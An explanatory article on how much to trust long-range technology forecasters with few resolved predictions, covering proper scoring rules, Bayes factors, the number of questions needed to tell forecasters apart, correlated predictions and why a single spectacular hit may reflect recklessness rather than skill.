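# Judging forecasters from a handful of long-range technology predictions

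## Why is a forecaster with a few long-range predictions hard to judge?

A probabilistic forecast states the chance that a defined event will happen by a defined date. Engineers, investors and futurists make such forecasts about technology decades ahead, such as fusion power on the grid or machines that can do most paid work. A forecast's horizon is the time between making it and its due date, and a long-range forecast has a horizon of ten years or more. Resolution is deciding, once the date comes, whether the event happened, under criteria that the forecaster may or may not have fixed in advance. Funders and governments can rarely wait for resolution, so they must decide how much to believe people who have had only three or four long-range forecasts come due, or none.

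Suppose that in 2000 an engineer gave a 30% chance that a fusion power station would be selling electricity by the end of 2025. No station was. This doesn't show that the engineer's forecast was wrong, because it implied a 70% chance of that outcome. It doesn't show that the forecast was right either, because the outcome is also consistent with the forecasts of two colleagues who said 2% and 45%. The outcome favours the 2% forecast, which gave it the highest probability, but only slightly, and a few more outcomes like this would not settle much.

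Forecasters never learn the true probability of an event, only whether it happened, as MacKay (2025) explains in *Who has the best probabilities?* In 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 34 people for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. Specialists in nuclear proliferation answered 11% on average and the others 18%. No one used such a weapon, so the specialists came out ahead when Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. But Tetlock and colleagues point out that the yearly risk may have been 5% and the world lucky, or the risk may have been a billion times smaller. A yearly risk of 5% compounds to about 72% over 25 years, in which case both groups' answers were far too low and the specialists' were further off. When Tetlock and colleagues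 rescored everyone as if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists did worse than the others.

Arguments about forecasters often confuse three questions that this example separates. The first is whether the prediction came true, which depends on the state of the world on the due date. The second is whether the probability was sensible when given, which depends on what the forecaster knew, or could have known, at the time. The third is how much weight the person's next probability deserves, which is what "credibility" means from here on.

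Two forecasters with the same score may not be equally worth consulting on the next question. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two forecasters in 1997 who both put the chance of a nuclear-armed North Korea by 2007 at 18%. One gives the regime only a 20% chance of surviving but is 90% sure it will have a bomb if it does. The other gives the regime a 90% chance of surviving but only a 20% chance of having a bomb if it does. North Korea survived and tested a weapon in 2006, so both were wrong by the same amount. Someone who wants an opinion on another country's weapons programme should prefer the forecaster who was 90% sure of the bomb, because that forecaster's mistake was about the regime's survival.

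Assessors use the base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened in the past, to help judge whether a probability was sensible. They first have to decide which events are of the same kind. Counting every country, including Iceland and Fiji, would have made nuclear proliferation look far rarer, so Tetlock and colleagues restricted their questions to plausible candidates. The choice is harder for fusion because there is no earlier fusion station to count. An assessor might count all the energy technologies that engineers once expected within 25 years, or only those that had already worked in a laboratory, and would get different rates.

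Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies: of the things a well-calibrated person gives 70%, about 70% happen. It belongs to a set of forecasts and never to one. An engineer with four forecasts, at 10%, 30%, 60% and 80%, has one forecast at each level and nothing to take a frequency of. Calibration is also cheap to fake. A person who gives every question its group's base rate will be well calibrated and will never tell a likely event from an unlikely one. (Statisticians use the word "resolution" for that second ability as well, which causes confusion; here it keeps the sense of settling a forecast.)

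### Scoring a probability

Forecasting researchers mostly use two formulas. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability f and the outcome x, where x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over questions:

Brier score = (f − x)²

The engineer at 30% gets (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, and would have got (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 had a fusion station opened in time. Lower is better, and a person who always answers 50% always gets 0.25. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened:

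Log score = ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Here the engineer gets ln 0.7 = −0.36, against ln 0.3 = −1.20 if the station had opened. Closer to zero is better. (Some authors flip the sign of one score or the other.)

The Brier and log scores treat confident mistakes differently. If an event happens, someone who gave it 1% has a Brier score of 0.98, and someone who gave it 0.1% has nearly the same, 0.998. Their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9, and a forecast of zero gets minus infinity. Tetlock and colleagues had to replace each zero with 1% before they could use logarithms, because their scale offered nothing between 0 and 10% and 65% of all the answers were zeros. They still recommend the log score where the worry is a rare catastrophe, because it heavily penalizes forecasters who dismiss one that then happens.

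Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters expect their best score by stating what they really believe. For the Brier score the proof is short. If a forecaster believes p and says q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster's answer has no effect on p(1 − p), and the remaining term is smallest when q equals p. An engineer who believes 30% and says so expects a score of 0.21. Saying 10% instead raises the expected score to 0.25. If the score were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the same engineer would expect 0.42 for an honest 30% and 0.30 for saying zero, and would do better to lie.

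### Muehlhauser's seven obstacles

Even with formulas like these, the many long-range forecasts of the 1960s, 70s and 80s are hard to grade. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to learn from them for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and mostly failed. He found a few studies that had graded large collections, but all had serious defects. He gathered old forecasts to grade himself, then decided it wasn't worth the effort. Finally, he commissioned a new study from the researchers who had done one of the more transparent earlier ones, and that was hard to learn from too. He gives seven reasons for these difficulties.

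The main problem is vague wording. A 1977 forecast put the average fuel efficiency of American cars in 2000 at 27 to 29 miles per gallon, and a 1980 forecast had world population growing from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. Both are specific enough to grade. But a 1964 forecast predicted that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Wide access could mean thousands, millions or billions of people, and because the internet grew steadily, the forecast came true in a different decade under each reading. Another 1964 forecast predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 but gave no accuracy figure. Long horizons make this worse because forecasters have to describe technologies and measures that nobody has defined yet.

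The article's notes, printed in full in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, describe a way to judge loosely worded predictions. The forecaster names a judge and forecasts the judge's verdict. The forecasting site Metaculus did this for a question on whether "low-energy nuclear reaction" devices would prove effective before 2019, with two named judges and three physicists in reserve in case they disagreed. The method is often too expensive, and the forecaster has to predict the judges as well as the technology. Over 25 years, the judges may also retire or die.

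Some precise forecasts still cannot be checked. A forecaster in 1967 expected about 232 million Americans aged 14 and over by 2000. The commissioned study found two sources for the actual figure, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. An agency may stop collecting the relevant statistics before a forecast's target date.

Muehlhauser found that forecasters in these exercises often gave no degree of confidence, or used words such as "possibly" and "likely", which readers interpret very differently. If half of a person's predictions came true, that is the expected result if they gave each one a 50% chance, but a bad result if they gave each one 90%. Without the probabilities, an assessor cannot use either formula.

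Even when forecasts include probabilities, a score means little unless the assessor knows how hard the questions were. A person can collect successes by predicting that world population will exceed 5 billion in ten years, or look well calibrated by giving 50% to coin tosses. The assessor needs a baseline, which is the score that a naive method, such as extending the past trend or polling educated laypeople, would have earned on the same questions. Old forecasting exercises rarely allow one, but Tetlock's data do. On the 25-year nuclear proliferation questions, giving every country a probability of zero would have earned a Brier score of 0.12, where lower is better. Forecasters without special expertise averaged 0.08 and specialists 0.05, so both groups beat the baseline and specialists did best. But a reader who saw only the 0.08 and compared it with the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%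 would have greatly overestimated the forecasters' skill. Ignoring difficulty can also make a forecaster look worse than they are. Huang's *Track Records* notes that a top scientist who takes on only extremely difficult questions may end up with a worse record than a weaker colleague.

Muehlhauser's fifth complaint is about incentives. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent long-range studies ever went back to check them, and few organisers had forecasters compete on the same questions. Some organisers who did plan to check the forecasts used an improper scoring rule. MacKay shows that even under a proper rule, a prize for first place alone tempts trailing forecasters to exaggerate. Muehlhauser's sixth complaint is that when one group of forecasters does better than another, it is very hard to tell without a randomised trial whether the cause was its method,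 its people or its luck with questions.

His last reason was that his best evidence, which came from Tetlock's projects, might not apply to his own work. Researchers in those projects wrote the questions carefully so that each would have a clear answer. Open Philanthropy's staff wrote their forecasts quickly while filling in grant paperwork, often in imprecise terms and without base rates. The same problem arises whenever someone uses a track record on one kind of question to judge forecasts on another. Good forecasts of solar panel prices, which follow a long trend, may be little evidence of a person's judgement about a machine that nobody has built.

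Not all seven obstacles are permanent. Tetlock's long-range forecasts, which came due after Muehlhauser wrote, had precise questions, numerical probabilities, a proper score and a baseline, but they took 25 years and concern countries more than technologies. Tetlock and colleagues also acknowledge the small samples and rushed answers. For AI, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) reports that seven of nine forecasters rated the question of how well long-term forecasting can work four or higher for importance, but that it ranked last of all the questions for feasibility. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues describe much the same position in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The arrival of artificial general intelligence, by which they mean systems able to do most economically valuable work at human level or better, is a one-time event that has not happened, so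 nobody has a record of predicting it.

### What an assessor still has to go on

Judging such a forecaster is a hard case of an old problem. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson who cannot judge the subject should choose between two experts who contradict each other. The layperson can weigh how each argues, who agrees with them, and their credentials, interests and track records. Philosophers have often treated track records as the best evidence, but Huang gives a reason for caution even when those records are complete and public. In her computer model, simulated scientists estimate the bias of a coin, and each can see how well the others have predicted the tosses so far. When they also adopt the opinions of those with the best records, the group ends up less accurate and worse at recognising its real experts than when everyone relies on their own tosses, because opinion settles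 too early around a few people.

Long-range technology forecasters seldom have a complete record. A few of their predictions may have come due, and those outcomes are some evidence of skill. Others can be partly checked early, because someone who expects a technology in 2045 usually expects certain things to have happened by 2030. Many forecasters also answer questions that resolve within months, though Sarma and colleagues warn that someone well calibrated on next year's test scores may be poorly calibrated on a loosely defined event decades away. If a forecaster has written down their reasoning, an assessor can examine it immediately.

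Forecasters also have incentives to make bold or vague predictions. A forecaster who raises money or sells books by promoting a vision of the future gains from a bold date long before anyone can check it, and one who words predictions vaguely may never have to admit a miss.

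## How much can three or four outcomes tell us?

Suppose that in 2010 two forecasters, Ada and Ben, each stated the chances of three things happening by the end of 2025. Ada gave 80% to electric cars making up most of the new cars sold in Norway, 70% to a computer beating the world's best Go players, and 10% to a fusion power station selling electricity. Ben gave the same events 60%, 40% and 30%. The first two happened and the third did not.

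Ada gave more probability than Ben to the right answer on every question, so she has the better score. To find out how much better, an assessor can compare the probabilities that each of them gave to all three outcomes together. Ada's was 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504 and Ben's was 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.168. (Multiplying treats the events as independent, which is roughly fair for cars, Go and fusion.) Dividing one by the other gives the Bayes factor:

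Bayes factor for Ada = 0.504 / 0.168 = 3

What happened was three times as probable on Ada's numbers as on Ben's.

The log scores contain the same information. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so Ada's total log score is ln 0.504 = −0.69 and Ben's is ln 0.168 = −1.78. The gap is 1.10, or ln 3. The difference between two people's total log scores on the same questions is therefore the log of the Bayes factor, as Kass and Raftery (1995) show in *Bayes Factors* for statistical models in general. Brier scores cannot be converted to a Bayes factor this way. MacKay notes that only the log score gives the same total whether an assessor scores independent events one at a time or all together.

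### From a score to a degree of trust

How far to trust Ada now depends partly on how far the assessor trusted her before. Bayes's theorem puts this in terms of odds:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

An assessor who starts with no preference, at 1 to 1, ends at 3 to 1 for Ada, or 75%. One who starts at 4 to 1 for Ben, because Ben is an experienced engineer and Ada is a stranger, ends at 4 to 3 for Ben, or 43% for Ada. The assessors can use these percentages to weight Ada's and Ben's forecasts. If Ada gives a new technology a 90% chance and Ben gives it 50%, the first assessor's blended forecast is 80%.

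Ada would lose her lead if just one of the three results changed, for example if no computer had beaten the best Go players by 2025.

| | Computer wins at Go | Computer does not win |
|---|---|---|
| Probability Ada gave to the three outcomes | 0.504 | 0.216 |
| Probability Ben gave to them | 0.168 | 0.252 |
| Bayes factor for Ada | 3 | 0.86 |
| Ada's total log score | −0.69 | −1.53 |
| Ben's total log score | −1.78 | −1.38 |
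| Ada's Brier score | 0.047 | 0.180 |
| Ben's Brier score | 0.203 | 0.137 |

Ben now leads narrowly on both scores. The assessor with no initial preference would put 46% on Ada instead of 75%, and the blended forecast for the new technology would drop from 80% to 68%.

Kass and Raftery suggest a rough scale for reading these numbers. A factor between 1 and 3 is "not worth more than a bare mention", 3 to 20 is positive evidence, 20 to 150 is strong, and anything higher is very strong. Ada's perfect run barely reaches the positive band. Three questions have eight possible patterns of outcomes, and the one that occurred was the most favourable to her. An assessor could have worked out in 2010 that these forecasts would never produce more than 3 to 1 for Ada. Even if her probabilities had been exactly right, Ben would have come out ahead in 37% of cases.

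The factor also doesn't measure how good either forecaster is. Someone who answered 50% to every question would have given the three outcomes a probability of 0.125. Ada's probability was 4 times that, but Ben's was only 1.3 times, so his record is hardly distinguishable from answering 50% every time.

In early 2022, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI researcher, gave it 16%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano wrote that a gold medal should count as evidence for Yudkowsky by a factor of 2, and that the lack of one should count for Christiano by a factor of about 1.1 (0.92 divided by 0.84). In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete*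 (2025) reported that the Olympiad had certified DeepMind's result. OpenAI had evaluated its own model on the problems. Christiano confirmed the outcome when a prediction market on the question settled as yes.

One commenter on the post thought it more reasonable to give Yudkowsky about 1.05 times Christiano's weight than twice, since neither man had put much effort into the question. Christiano largely agreed, pointing out that the bet compared a few hours' thinking by each of them, whereas observers want to know whose general picture of AI is right. I think the discount is correct and applies to Ada too, so a factor of 3 on cars, Go and fusion should count as a smaller factor on whatever she predicts next. The commenter also said he would have shifted his weights further if the gold had come in 2022 instead of 2025, but a yes-or-no question about 2025 doesn't capture that difference.

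### What one question is worth

An assessor can work out how much evidence to expect before any outcome is in. Take a series of questions on which the true chance is always 80%. One forecaster says 80% each time and a rival says 60%. Whenever the event happens, the gap between their log scores moves by ln(0.8/0.6) = 0.288 in favour of the accurate forecaster. Whenever it fails to happen, the gap moves by ln(0.2/0.4) = −0.693, in favour of the rival. On average:

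expected gain per question = 0.8 × 0.288 − 0.2 × 0.693 ≈ 0.092

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Odds of 20 to 1, where Kass and Raftery's "strong" band begins, require a gap of ln 20, or about 3.0. At 0.092 per question, that takes about 33 independent questions. The number of questions needed depends heavily on how far apart the two forecasters' probabilities are.

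| Rival's forecast (truth is 80%) | Expected gain per question | Questions to reach 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.832 | 4 |
| 50% | 0.193 | 16 |
| 60% | 0.092 | 33 |
| 70% | 0.026 | 116 |
| 75% | 0.007 | 428 |

Halving the gap between two forecasters' probabilities roughly quadruples the number of questions needed to tell them apart. Four outcomes are enough only when they flatly contradict each other. Four questions give an expected factor of about 1.4 against the rival at 60%.

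Actual results vary widely around these averages. On a single question the gap typically differs from its average by 0.39, more than four times the expected gain, because one failure wipes out more than two successes. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules*, give the general rule that over n independent questions the expected evidence grows in proportion to n, while the noise grows only with the square root of n. After four questions the expected gain is 0.37 and the noise is 0.78, and the expected gain doesn't match the noise until about 18 questions. Even after 33, the accurate forecaster has reached odds of 20 to 1 only about half the time, and the rival is ahead about 11% of the time.

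Dawid and Musio's rule also covers real forecasters, who are never exactly right. For them, the evidence grows with the difference between the two forecasters' distances from the truth. If the true chance is 70%, someone who says 80% and someone who says 60% are both ten points off. The log score favours the 60% by less than 0.007 a question, so an assessor would need more than 450 questions to reach 20 to 1. Failing to tell them apart matters little, because they are about equally good.

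### What simulations find

Nikos Bosse simulated a more varied contest in Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*. He drew 1,000 true probabilities at random between 0 and 1 and generated an outcome from each. One forecaster always gave the true probability. Four others gave it with random error, each with more than the last. Bosse added the error to the log odds, which treats a shift from 94.5% to 99.5% as much larger than one from 50% to 55%. He scored everyone with the log score, tested whether the perfect forecaster's lead was statistically significant at the 5% level, and repeated the exercise 1,000 times.

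Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, the test picked out the perfect forecaster less than half the time. Choosing the forecaster with the better score worked more often, but not reliably. Over 50 questions, the noisiest forecaster outscored the perfect one about 8% of the time. A forecaster with half as much noise, whose probabilities were off by 6.5 percentage points on average, did so about 24% of the time.

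A reader of Bosse's post offered a check that needs no simulation. Suppose every event has a 45% chance of happening, and that an accurate forecaster says 45% while a biased one says 55%. The biased forecaster gets the better score whenever more than half the events happen. The chance of this is 24% with 51 questions and 8% with 201. The same calculation for three questions gives 43%, so picking the forecaster with the better score would identify the accurate one only slightly more often than tossing a coin.

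Another comment asked whether a difference matters if 100 questions cannot reveal it. Bosse replied that being consistently ten points off is meaningfully worse, yet hard to detect with standard tests. An error of ten points will rarely change a funder's decision about a cheap research grant, but it may well change one about a power station.

Other calculations suggest a problem of similar scale. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated two-person contests over 100 questions. A forecaster with a typical error of 10 points beat one with a typical error of 15 points about three times in four. MacKay calculates that someone who is always ten points off has a 16% chance of beating a perfect forecaster over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400.

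MacKay also gives a quick test for comparing two real forecasters when nobody knows the events' true probabilities. Luck alone gives the gap between their average Brier scores a standard deviation of at most the typical difference between their forecasts divided by the square root of the number of questions. Ada's and Ben's forecasts typically differed by 0.24 over three questions, so the standard deviation is at most 0.24/√3, or about 0.14. Ada's lead was 0.157, little more than one standard deviation, and MacKay would want about two before ruling out luck.

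Researchers who compare AI forecasting systems run into the same limits with far more data than any long-range forecaster will have. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) used 202 questions from a Metaculus tournament to test whether AI models forecast better after seeing one another's reasoning. In one of its set-ups, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 0.05 or more in the average log score. That is roughly the gap between forecasting 80% and forecasting 66% for events that happen 80% of the time. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, estimates that it would take between 2,200 and 15,500 predictions to separate a good agent from the market consensus, although 50 rounds of questions easily separate one from a random guesser. A short record can therefore expose forecasters who know nothing, but it can't rank those who are all fairly good.

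### Why four forecasts cannot show calibration

Ada's three forecasts all have different probabilities, as the engineer's four did, so we have no frequency to compare with any of them. MacKay's formula for the calibration part of the Brier score therefore gives the same number as her full Brier score and adds no information.

Even four forecasts at the same probability would tell us little about a forecaster's calibration. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of four independent events. There is a 41% chance that exactly three happen and a 35% chance that two or fewer do. An overconfident forecaster whose 70% predictions come true only half the time still has a 31% chance of seeing three or four happen. Estimating how often a forecaster's 70% predictions come true to within ten percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes about 80 such predictions.

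### Predictions that rest on the same assumption

All these figures assume independent questions, and Bosse warns that related ones reduce the effective sample size. Long-range technology forecasts are often related. Someone who in 2000 expected computing to become far cheaper might have made ten predictions that depended on it, including phones that take dictation, cheap genome sequencing, usable machine translation and self-driving cars. If all ten came true, the record would look impressive, but much of it would come from one correct prediction about the cost of computing.

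In the extreme case, all ten events happen if computing gets cheap and none happens if it doesn't. Say Ada gave each event 80% and Ben gave each 60%. If they all happen, each one favors Ada by a factor of 1.33 (80/60), and multiplying the ten factors gives her a lead of nearly 18 to 1. Her lead should be only 1.33 to 1, because all ten outcomes depend on whether computing got cheap and so count as one piece of evidence. If computing stays expensive, multiplying puts Ada more than 1,000 to 1 behind when she should be 2 to 1 behind.

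Most related predictions are only partly tied together. Survey statisticians have a formula for this, because ten people from the same household tell a pollster less than ten strangers do. If r is the correlation between any two of the results, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, then n results are worth only this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten predictions with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as 10/5.5, or 1.8, independent ones. At that correlation, even a thousand would be equivalent to fewer than two. Small correlations also matter, since separating 80% from 60% takes 33 independent questions but about 95 at r = 0.02.

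Nobody can estimate r from a handful of outcomes, so the assessor has to judge it by asking what each prediction depended on. A more exact method, which follows from Kass and Raftery's version of the log score, is to score each forecast using the probability the forecaster would have given after learning the earlier results. For example, someone who would have raised the probability of machine translation from 60% to 95% after learning that phones could take dictation gets very little credit for also being right about translation. But forecasters rarely write down such conditional probabilities, and an assessor who fills them in afterwards is guessing, so it is usually safer to group predictions by their main assumption and treat each group as one or two results.

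### When one outcome is enough

A single outcome can still be decisive if someone was extremely confident and wrong. Suppose one engineer gave a technology a 1% chance of arriving by 2025, another gave it 50%, and it arrived. Their log scores are ln 0.01 = −4.61 and ln 0.5 = −0.69. The gap of 3.91 is a Bayes factor of 50, which is stronger evidence than 33 questions like Ada and Ben's would give on average. An assessor who had trusted the first engineer ten times as much as the second should now favour the second by 5 to 1.

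If the technology had not arrived, the first engineer would have gained a factor of only 1.98. These gains multiply, so five independent forecasts of 1% for events that did not happen would put the first engineer 30 to 1 ahead of someone who said 50% each time. That record would be impressive only if the events were not obviously unlikely. The technology's arrival does not show that the second engineer has any skill either, since saying 50% requires none.

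The factor of 50 also depends on the engineer having meant 1% literally. Many people who say 1% mean only "very unlikely", and with 3% the factor would have been about 17. According to MacKay's formula, a small error in a forecast near 1% is penalized about 25 times as heavily under the log score as the same error near 50%. When Tetlock and colleagues replaced the zeros in their nuclear forecasts with 1%, they also set the penalty for each miss. If they had used 0.1%, the Bayes factor against a forecaster who said zero would have been ten times larger.

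Doubts about resolution weaken the evidence further. If there is a 5% chance that the question was settled wrongly, perhaps because the wording was loose, the first engineer's 1% forecast implies a 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 6%, chance of a reported "yes". The second engineer's 50% forecast still implies a 50% chance. The Bayes factor falls from 50 to about 8.

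## Is one spectacular correct prediction a sign of skill?

The factor of 50 assumes that the assessor was already following both engineers when the technology arrived. More often the surprise comes first, and journalists and investors then look for someone who predicted it. After Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, it became popular to search the past for gloomy forecasts that had come true, according to the public radio station WBAA (2012). Such a search misses everyone who made an equally bold prediction about something that never happened, and it seldom turns up the other forecasts of the people it does find.

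Those other predictions tend to be forgotten because nobody benefits from remembering them. The economist Steven Levitt said on the radio show Freakonomics that people who foresaw the financial crisis bring it up constantly, while nobody has a strong incentive to list someone's 118 false predictions. Levitt's mother predicted a stock market crash every year. She was right twice in 15 years and talked a lot about those two. Anyone who predicts a crash every year will predict every crash that happens, so her two correct predictions aren't evidence of good judgement.

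Lucky timing can also make a technology forecaster look skilled. Gwern Branwen's essay *Timing Technology* argues that every major success overshadows a long list of predecessors who did the same thing and were unlucky. The person we remember for predicting a technology may have had the same idea, for the same reasons, as a dozen people who were ten years early.

### Why a hit can count against a forecaster

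A correct prediction of an extreme event may be luck, and *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) argues that it can even be a sign of poor judgement. Extreme events are rare, so forecasters who give proper weight to everything they know will seldom predict one. Forecasters who overreact to a hunch predict them often, so they are more likely to have predicted the one that happens.

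Suppose two people forecast how much each of many technologies will improve over ten years, on a scale where the average technology scores 0 and the standard deviation is 1. About one technology in 44 scores above 2; call those exceptional. For each technology, each forecaster gets an early reading, which is the true score plus a random error that also has a standard deviation of 1. A very high reading is usually partly due to a lucky error, and with these numbers the best forecast is half the reading. When the reading is 3, the careful forecaster predicts 1.5 and the overreacting one predicts 3.

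| | Careful | Overreacting |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| How often the forecaster predicts an exceptional technology | 0.2% | 8% |
| Share of exceptional technologies the forecaster catches | 6% | 64% |
| Share of those predictions that come true | 61% | 18% |

The overreacting forecaster's average squared error is twice the other forecaster's, but the overreacting forecaster identifies ten times as many of the exceptional technologies. An assessor who looks only at those technologies will therefore pick the less accurate forecaster.

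A correct prediction deserves more suspicion when more forecasters are reckless. Suppose 50 of 1,000 forecasters are reckless and predict a given upheaval 20% of the time, regardless of the evidence. The other 950 are careful and predict it 2% of the time when it is coming. When it comes, 10 reckless forecasters and 19 careful ones have predicted it. About a third of those who were right are reckless, compared with a twentieth of all the forecasters.

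Most of the people who called the upheaval correctly are still careful, so a single hit doesn't prove recklessness. But if a second, unrelated upheaval follows, on average 2 reckless people and 0.38 careful ones will have called both, so someone who called both is 84% likely to be reckless. Denrell takes a similar view in a Harvard Business Review interview, *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), where he says that even two successful bold predictions are more likely a fluke.

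A failed call is stronger evidence of recklessness than a successful one, though. If careful people call the upheaval 0.1% of the time when it isn't coming, then 10 of the 11 or so people who call it wrongly are reckless. If the call comes true, the chance that the person is reckless falls from 91% to 34%. That is still well above the 5% for someone picked at random, so making the call at all raises the suspicion.

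### What the experiments and the Wall Street Journal data found

Denrell and Fang tested the idea in two laboratory experiments and on the Wall Street Journal's survey of professional economic forecasters. Denrell says that in the experiments, people who made extreme bets that succeeded were the worst predictors on average, even though others remembered them for their successes. According to Warwick Business School, where Denrell worked, the extreme predictions came from participants who were highly tolerant of risk and of differing from others.

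The newspaper data covered seven consecutive twice-yearly surveys in which about 50 economists forecast figures such as inflation and interest rates. According to a critical post on the finance blog Daily Speculations, the surveys ran from mid-2002 to mid-2005, and a forecast or an outcome counted as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the panel's average prediction. Economists who were better at calling extreme outcomes tended to have larger average errors (a correlation of 0.53). The economist who called the most, six, had the worst record, with forecasts that missed by 41.5% on average, against 17.4% for the others.

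Denrell also gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, one of the few who correctly forecast high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. Sohn credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous surveys, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

This is decent evidence for the pattern, but weaker than it looks. The panel had about 50 members but only seven survey dates, and everyone was forecasting the same outcomes, so a couple of surprises could have determined how the whole panel ranked. The 20% threshold is also generous, because it can count small departures from the consensus as extreme. Short-term American interest rates were around 1% in 2003, so a forecast of 1.25% against a consensus of 1% would have qualified.

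The blogger also complains about the short period, and objects that people whose forecasts often stray from the average will both correctly predict more extreme outcomes and make larger errors. That is true of people who stray at random, but it is also the effect that Denrell and Fang describe. If those who strayed had known something the others didn't, their errors would have been smaller.

Denrell says that the researchers chose this panel because its members had no incentive to make optimistic predictions. The members may have had other incentives. Mitchell and Pearce, who studied the same newspaper's panel, found evidence consistent with independent forecasters making more radical predictions than those at financial institutions. Some of the boldness may therefore have come from forecasters with good private judgement seeking attention, but that judgement doesn't help an assessor who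 sees only the published number.

*Forecaster Overconfidence and Market Survey Performance* reports a result consistent with the American data. In a German survey of stock market forecasts, the respondents whose forecasts varied most also had the largest squared errors.

None of these are technology forecasts. According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang extends the warning to people who correctly predict a wildly successful disruptive technology, and fears that awards for forecasters will go to "a procession of cranks". The logic carries over because breakthroughs are rare and hunches about them are common, but the size of the effect may differ. Economists forecasting six months ahead have plenty of data and a well-informed consensus, so staying near that consensus is a good strategy. The consensus on a technology thirty years away may rest on very little, in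 which case departing from it would reduce accuracy less.

### Why the winner of a large contest may not be its best forecaster

Even when everyone answers the same questions and every miss counts, a less skilled forecaster can finish first in a large field. Aldous shows this by extending the two-person contests described earlier. Each simulated contest has 100 questions, with true probabilities from 5% to 95%, and a contestant's skill is measured by the typical error in their probabilities. When only two people compete, the more skilled one usually wins.

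| Gap between the two contestants' typical errors | Chance that the more accurate one scores better |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 73–78% |
| 10 points | 87–92% |
| 15 points | 95–97% |

Aldous then ran a contest with 300 contestants, whose typical errors were spread evenly from 0 to 30 points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the very best never won.

The best contestants all give nearly the same answers, so they get nearly the same score. Less accurate contestants scatter around the truth, and there are many of them, so a few will happen to err towards what actually occurred. Suppose that every event has a true chance of 50%. A perfect forecaster always says 50% and gets exactly 25 squared-error points over 100 questions. Someone who randomly says 30% or 70% has an expected score of 29, with a standard deviation of about 2, and so has roughly a 2% chance of beating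 the perfect forecaster. One such rival is unlikely to win, but in a field of 300 with typical errors of up to 30 percentage points, Aldous expects a winning score of about 23, which is better than the perfect forecaster's 25.

The effect weakens when nobody is very accurate. When typical errors ranged from 15 to 45 points, the best contestants became the likeliest winners, though they still won less often than one might guess. Aldous also notes that his model unrealistically assumes that contestants have no general tendency to guess too high or too low and that their errors are independent. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, which probably leaves fewer lucky outliers.

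There is also evidence that tournament results reflect skill. Aldous quotes research on a tournament whose organisers picked out the top performers each year, known as superforecasters. The research found that they stayed accurate two years in a row, over hundreds of questions. Aldous thinks the assumption that winning shows ability still deserves scrutiny. But the superforecasters had to do well again after they were selected, and someone famous for one technology prediction has usually not been tested that way.

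### When a bold call deserves credit

Denrell and Fang's result applies when an assessor knows only about the hit. If the assessor has a complete list of the person's forecasts, with their probabilities, a hit can only help, though the other forecasts may outweigh it. Suppose that a certain kind of upheaval happens in 2% of cases, and that a bold forecaster gives it a 20% chance every time while a rival gives it 2%. When an upheaval happens, the bold forecaster gains a Bayes factor of 10 (0.20/0.02). Each time one doesn't, the rival gains a factor of 1.225 (0.98/0.80), so twelve uneventful questions outweigh the hit. After 50 independent questions with one upheaval among them, the full record favours the rival by about 2,000 to 1, whereas an assessor who had heard only about the upheaval would favour the bold forecaster by 10 to 1.

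An assessor who distrusts a lone hit is therefore guessing that the forecaster also had misses the assessor cannot see. That suspicion should shrink as the list of the forecaster's predictions becomes more complete, and disappear if the full list contains no misses. For long-range forecasts, the list needs to include bold predictions that have not yet come due. One hit out of two bold predictions is much more impressive than one hit alongside forty others that nobody can check before 2045.

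Credit also depends on whether anyone in the field can foresee such events. Denrell, Liu and Maslach (2022), in *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders*, show that how strongly a success indicates skill depends on the ratio between good and poor performers' chances of success. If there are equal numbers of each, and half of the good performers succeed but only 5% of the poor ones do, a success is 91% likely to come from a good performer. If ten of the careful people in the field of 1,000 are replaced with ten who predict 60% of the upheavals that occur, the chance that a forecaster with one hit is among those ten is only 17%, but after two hits it is 60%. A second hit, which made recklessness more likely in the original field, now makes real foresight the best explanation.

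So the dispute is partly about whether such people exist. Denrell doubts that they are common in areas such as trading and start-ups. He contrasts these with the Olympic 100 metres, where nobody unskilled qualifies. Forecasting technology decades ahead seems closer to start-ups, but nobody has measured this.

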